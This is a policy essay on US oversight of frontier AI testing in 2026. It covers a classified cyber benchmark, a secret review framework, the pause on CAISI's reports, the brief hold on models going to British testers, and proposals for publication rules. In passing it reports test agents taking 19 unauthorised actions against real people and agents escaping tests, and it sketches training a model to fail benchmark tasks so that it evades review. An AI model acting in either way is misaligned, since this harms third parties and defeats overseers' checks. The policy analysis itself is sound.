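In June 2026, President Trump ordered a second system for testing frontier models, separate from CAISI's. The Treasury and two security agencies designed it. Its benchmark measures only hacking ability, and the public can't read its rules. Over the next four months, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models and asked two developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had seen them.

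### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the government's official journal printed it three days later (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to build a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and decide the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was to design a voluntary framework under which developers can:

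- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, plans to give a new model to partners on 31 March and to the public on 1 May. The government could have it from 1 March and use it to look for flaws in federal systems. A partner that supplies software to hospitals would then have a month to repair its products before criminals could use the model. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90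 days.

The order leaves a "determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is loose, and Budd took it to mean the director decides when to share assessments with developers. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal from the non-profit Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu takes it to mean the director decides which models are covered. Liu's reading fits the text better, because the order refers to determining the threshold but only to "sharing" the assessments.

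The order gives NIST a minor role. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, while they built the benchmark and the framework. But the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST about the determination, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* account.

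The order also bars officials from using its testing section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later. Companies also can't sue to enforce the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short. The agencies seem to have defined them narrowly.

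### The unpublished framework

A White House official said that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, but would not describe its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports the official as saying that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" such things to everyone.

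On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on these discussions, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They said it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, which would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

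Testing a nearly finished model produces results that apply to what customers will get. However, the developer has less time to fix anything, and its staff may have been using the model for months. The framework may partly address internal use, because Axios' sources said that employees would have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, this could be one of the framework's most useful provisions, though it would apply for only 30 days.

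The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. An open-weight model needs testing before release more than a closed one does, because no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers would probably not submit their models to the NSA anyway, but an American company that planned to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos would apparently also fall outside the scheme.

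Smaller developers and those that publish their weights also have a commercial complaint. They told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". Others thought the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. A White House official has denied that the government approves releases. But two people familiar with the matter said in July that the administration was dictating which companies could have early access to the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. A security firm that gets such a model a month before its competitors has a considerable advantage, and without published criteria, its competitors can't tell why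 officials left them out.

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The White House still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and does not appear to have released it since.

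### What the June order to CAISI stopped

A week after Trump signed the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. The officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Nobody appears to have published the instruction, so outsiders have to infer its scope from what CAISI did next.

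CAISI kept publishing some work after the reported instruction. It finished an assessment of a Chinese model on 8 July, a month after the instruction (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*). Its publications list on NIST's website also includes the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an assessment of GLM-5.3, and the guidance of October and November. The instruction evidently didn't cover guidance, and if it ever covered Chinese models, officials relaxed it within weeks. It didn't cover every cyber result for American models either, because CAISI has since published some of those models' scores as comparisons.

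The pause probably applied to reports about American models, especially unreleased ones. CAISI had not published a report devoted to a named American model since 2024, so the public would have noticed little change. But the pause may have blocked reports that would otherwise have come out that summer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model only days before the export controls took the model offline. CAISI's findings would have helped people judge whether those controls were justified. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the executive order, yet no such report appeared after they completed the framework in August.

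Members of both parties objected. In June Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products. In August Khanna, a Democrat, objected to a narrower omission. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat their government's propaganda, although its instructions in the AI Action Plan were to study this and publish "as appropriate". Leaving out those results makes the reports more purely technical, which should please readers who found the earlier ones political, but readers can't know what else is missing if officials can remove a subject without announcing it.

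The Commerce Department had already taken down its announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department gave no explanation. The deletion made the agreements harder for outsiders to find but did not cancel them.

### The request to hold models back from Britain

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan writes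 in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

The American official said the government wanted to make sure its own country's systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic appears to have complied. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was working with the government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. METR, an American non-profit, tested the model, so Anthropic could evidently accommodate an outside tester. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI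 declined to comment to Bloomberg.

There was some reason to worry about UK AISI's security. Nolan reports that during its cyber tests in July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 involving Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. But the official isn't reported to have mentioned this incident, and agents had also escaped from American companies' tests.

Keeping British testers waiting also makes models less secure, because testers who start on the day of release are racing criminals to find the same flaws. Transformer notes that Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. In the Alder example, if American agencies used the full 30 days, UK AISI could start on 31 March as a trusted partner, or on 1 May with everyone else if it didn't qualify. Axios'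 sources didn't know whether any foreign government would qualify.

The request would also have affected what the public could learn, because UK AISI publishes far more about American models than CAISI does. If UK AISI had permanently lost early access, the public would have had almost no government findings about a new American model when it went on sale.

On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The restriction was evidently short, but it showed that UK AISI's access depends on the American government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

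### Who directs the American centre

CAISI has no legal protection from the politicians above it, who removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed. In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

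*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November, described the result. The centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials described its informal reporting line to the White House, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. The article's claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, because assessments and guidance came out after June. Some critics feared that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry.

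The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks. Neither is relevant to whether the centre may publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

Cairncross has unusual influence over the testing process. He was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing reports, his office asked companies to keep models from British testers, and the NSA's director must consult him about covered models. Under the October plan, senior CAISSI staff would also report to him. There is no public evidence that he or anyone else has changed a test result, but few people outside the government could tell if someone had.

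A serious argument for bringing the staff closer to the White House is that testers' independence is worth little if the people making decisions ignore them. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. Its director was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, but the outcome depended on a contest among senior officials and business leaders.

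UK AISI is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director. The institute still publishes unwelcome findings about American models, so an institute can be both influential and open. But the comparison is imperfect, because a British minister has less to lose than an American one when a report embarrasses OpenAI or Anthropic.

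### What secrecy protects

The best reason to keep a test secret is that developers could cheat on it. Suppose the classified benchmark has 50 tasks, any model that solves at least 25 must be reviewed, and Alder's model solves 27. If Alder knew the tasks and the threshold, it could avoid the review by training the model to fail three of the tasks it now solves, even though the model would still be nearly as good at hacking.

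This is a reason to keep the tasks secret from developers, but the present arrangement mainly keeps information from everyone else. The agencies may share their assessments with developers, who can also learn from a bare ruling on whether a model is covered. If Alder learns that a weak model is not covered and a slightly stronger one is, it knows roughly where the threshold lies. A large company that submits several models a year will soon have a good idea of the threshold, which a newcomer will lack.

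Findings can also help attackers. A report that explains how testers bypassed a model's safeguards, or which flaws the model found in a widely used program, is dangerous until someone fixes the problem. A general statement that a model is very good at hacking is much less dangerous, and developers often publish such statements themselves, as OpenAI did about Astra in August. After such an announcement, the government protects little by withholding its own general conclusion.

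Companies may also cooperate more if they trust the government with their secrets. The Congressional Research Service says participants could face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and warns that malicious actors could target the federal systems that store the answers. These are good reasons to restrict access to companies' data, but not to keep the rules of the review secret.

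### What secrecy costs

Errors in a secret test can go unnoticed for a long time. Staff at Japan's institute noticed the faulty settings that had made GLM-5.3 look nearly harmless, but the benchmark was public, so anyone who ran it could have noticed them. If the NSA made a similar mistake on its classified benchmark, it might conclude that a dangerous model was not covered, and no outsider could rerun the test. Liu makes a related objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

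The agencies' technical capacity is also in doubt. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Published results would let outsiders judge whether the testers were still doing competent work.

Secret criteria are even less useful for checking commitments. Suppose Alder promises to submit every covered frontier model for review and then releases a model without one. To tell whether Alder broke its promise, an outsider would need to know what counts as covered, whether Alder asked the government, and what the government answered, none of which is public. Alder could therefore say that it follows the federal framework, and no journalist or customer could show that it doesn't.

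The framework is also unlikely to gain legal force in the ways that published guidance can. California could hardly let developers follow a federal document instead of its own reporting rules if nobody could read the document. A court would struggle to treat the framework as a standard of reasonable care for a company that had never seen it.

Secrecy may also hurt American business. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) released in August, Democratic senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese ones seem cheaper and more predictable to use. A foreign bank choosing a model has to consider whether Washington might suddenly withdraw it, and that risk would be easier to judge if the bank knew the rules.

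### Keeping the tasks secret and publishing the rest

Most of these drawbacks come from treating everything about a test as equally sensitive, when some kinds of information are much more dangerous to disclose than others.

| Information | Danger if it is public | What outsiders lose if it is secret | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers train on them, and attackers learn from them | They can't judge how hard the test is | Release old tasks after replacing them |
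| Threshold | Developers aim just below it | They can't tell which models are covered | Publish a description now and the number later |
| An unrepaired flaw | Attackers use it | Very little | Wait for the repair |
| Overall result | Attackers learn which model is best | They can't check the developer's claims | Publish after a short, fixed delay |
| Who reviews models, for how long, and who gets early access | Almost none | They can't detect favouritism | Publish at once |

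NIST already keeps tasks secret while publishing methods. In its AI Technology Evaluation, outside groups supply nonpublic datasets, each with a meaningful task, and developers submit models for testing on them. Every model is tested with the same data, metrics and scoring, according to Defense One (2026).

Publishing the method alone isn't enough to earn trust, because a test can have a sound method and still use tasks that are too easy. An agency could let a few outside experts with security clearance inspect the tasks and publish their opinion of them. It could also use a simple cryptographic technique to prove that it hadn't moved the threshold to suit a particular company. Before testing a model, it would write down the threshold with some random text, run the document through a standard program, and publish the short code that comes out. Nobody could work out the threshold from the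 code, but changing a single character of the document would produce a different code. When the agency released the document a year later, anyone could run the program again and confirm that the threshold hadn't changed.

The simplest remedy for most results is to publish them after a delay. UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. After about half a year, attackers can often download a model nearly as capable as the one in a secret report, so the report's general conclusions no longer need protection. A six-month delay would be too long for customers who have to choose a model now, but short enough to find out whether a developer's claims at launch were true. The agency should fix the delay in advance, because officials who can extend it case by case will be most tempted to do so when a report is embarrassing.

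### Outside assessors and a legal footing

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would bring outsiders into the classified work. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate some federally funded research centres to assess the standards for testing frontier models. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience with the agencies involved. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud computing services for federal use.

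The proposal would provide the outside check that the NSA's process lacks. Because the centres' contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers, unlike many private auditors. But they depend on the government, and several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch a technical error such as the one in Japan, but they might be slower to complain if an official suppressed a finding. The public wouldn't see their work either, unless the agencies let each centre publish a sentence saying whether it agreed with the decision.

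Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what a company does. This proposal would be easy to adopt because the criteria would reveal nothing about any model. A small firm that maintains software for water plants could then see whether it qualified, and complain if a larger rival got access and it didn't.

Congress could make the American centre harder to push aside. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the centre into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST, according to Transformer. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private auditors. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in a different department,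 because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian body in charge of overseeing frontier models. She told Nolan that this work should happen where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

More money would help the centre, which has about $15 million this year, counting half of a two-year government loan. UK AISI has almost six times as much. But neither money nor a permanent place in law would have prevented the pause in June, because officials could give the same instruction to a larger, permanent centre. A statute would have to address publication directly. For example, it could require a public summary of every completed evaluation within six months, and let officials withhold one only if they gave Congress written reasons. It could also give the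 director a fixed term, so that removing a director after four days would require a stated cause.

Even with such a law, the centre would still test American models by agreement, and a company that knew a summary would follow might refuse to submit its next model or might negotiate for less access. Congress could prevent this by making access compulsory for the largest developers. If it prefers to keep testing voluntary, it could instead require the centre to publish which companies have agreed to be tested and when it received each model. Those facts would not help an attacker, and developers missing from the list would have to explain their absence to customers.
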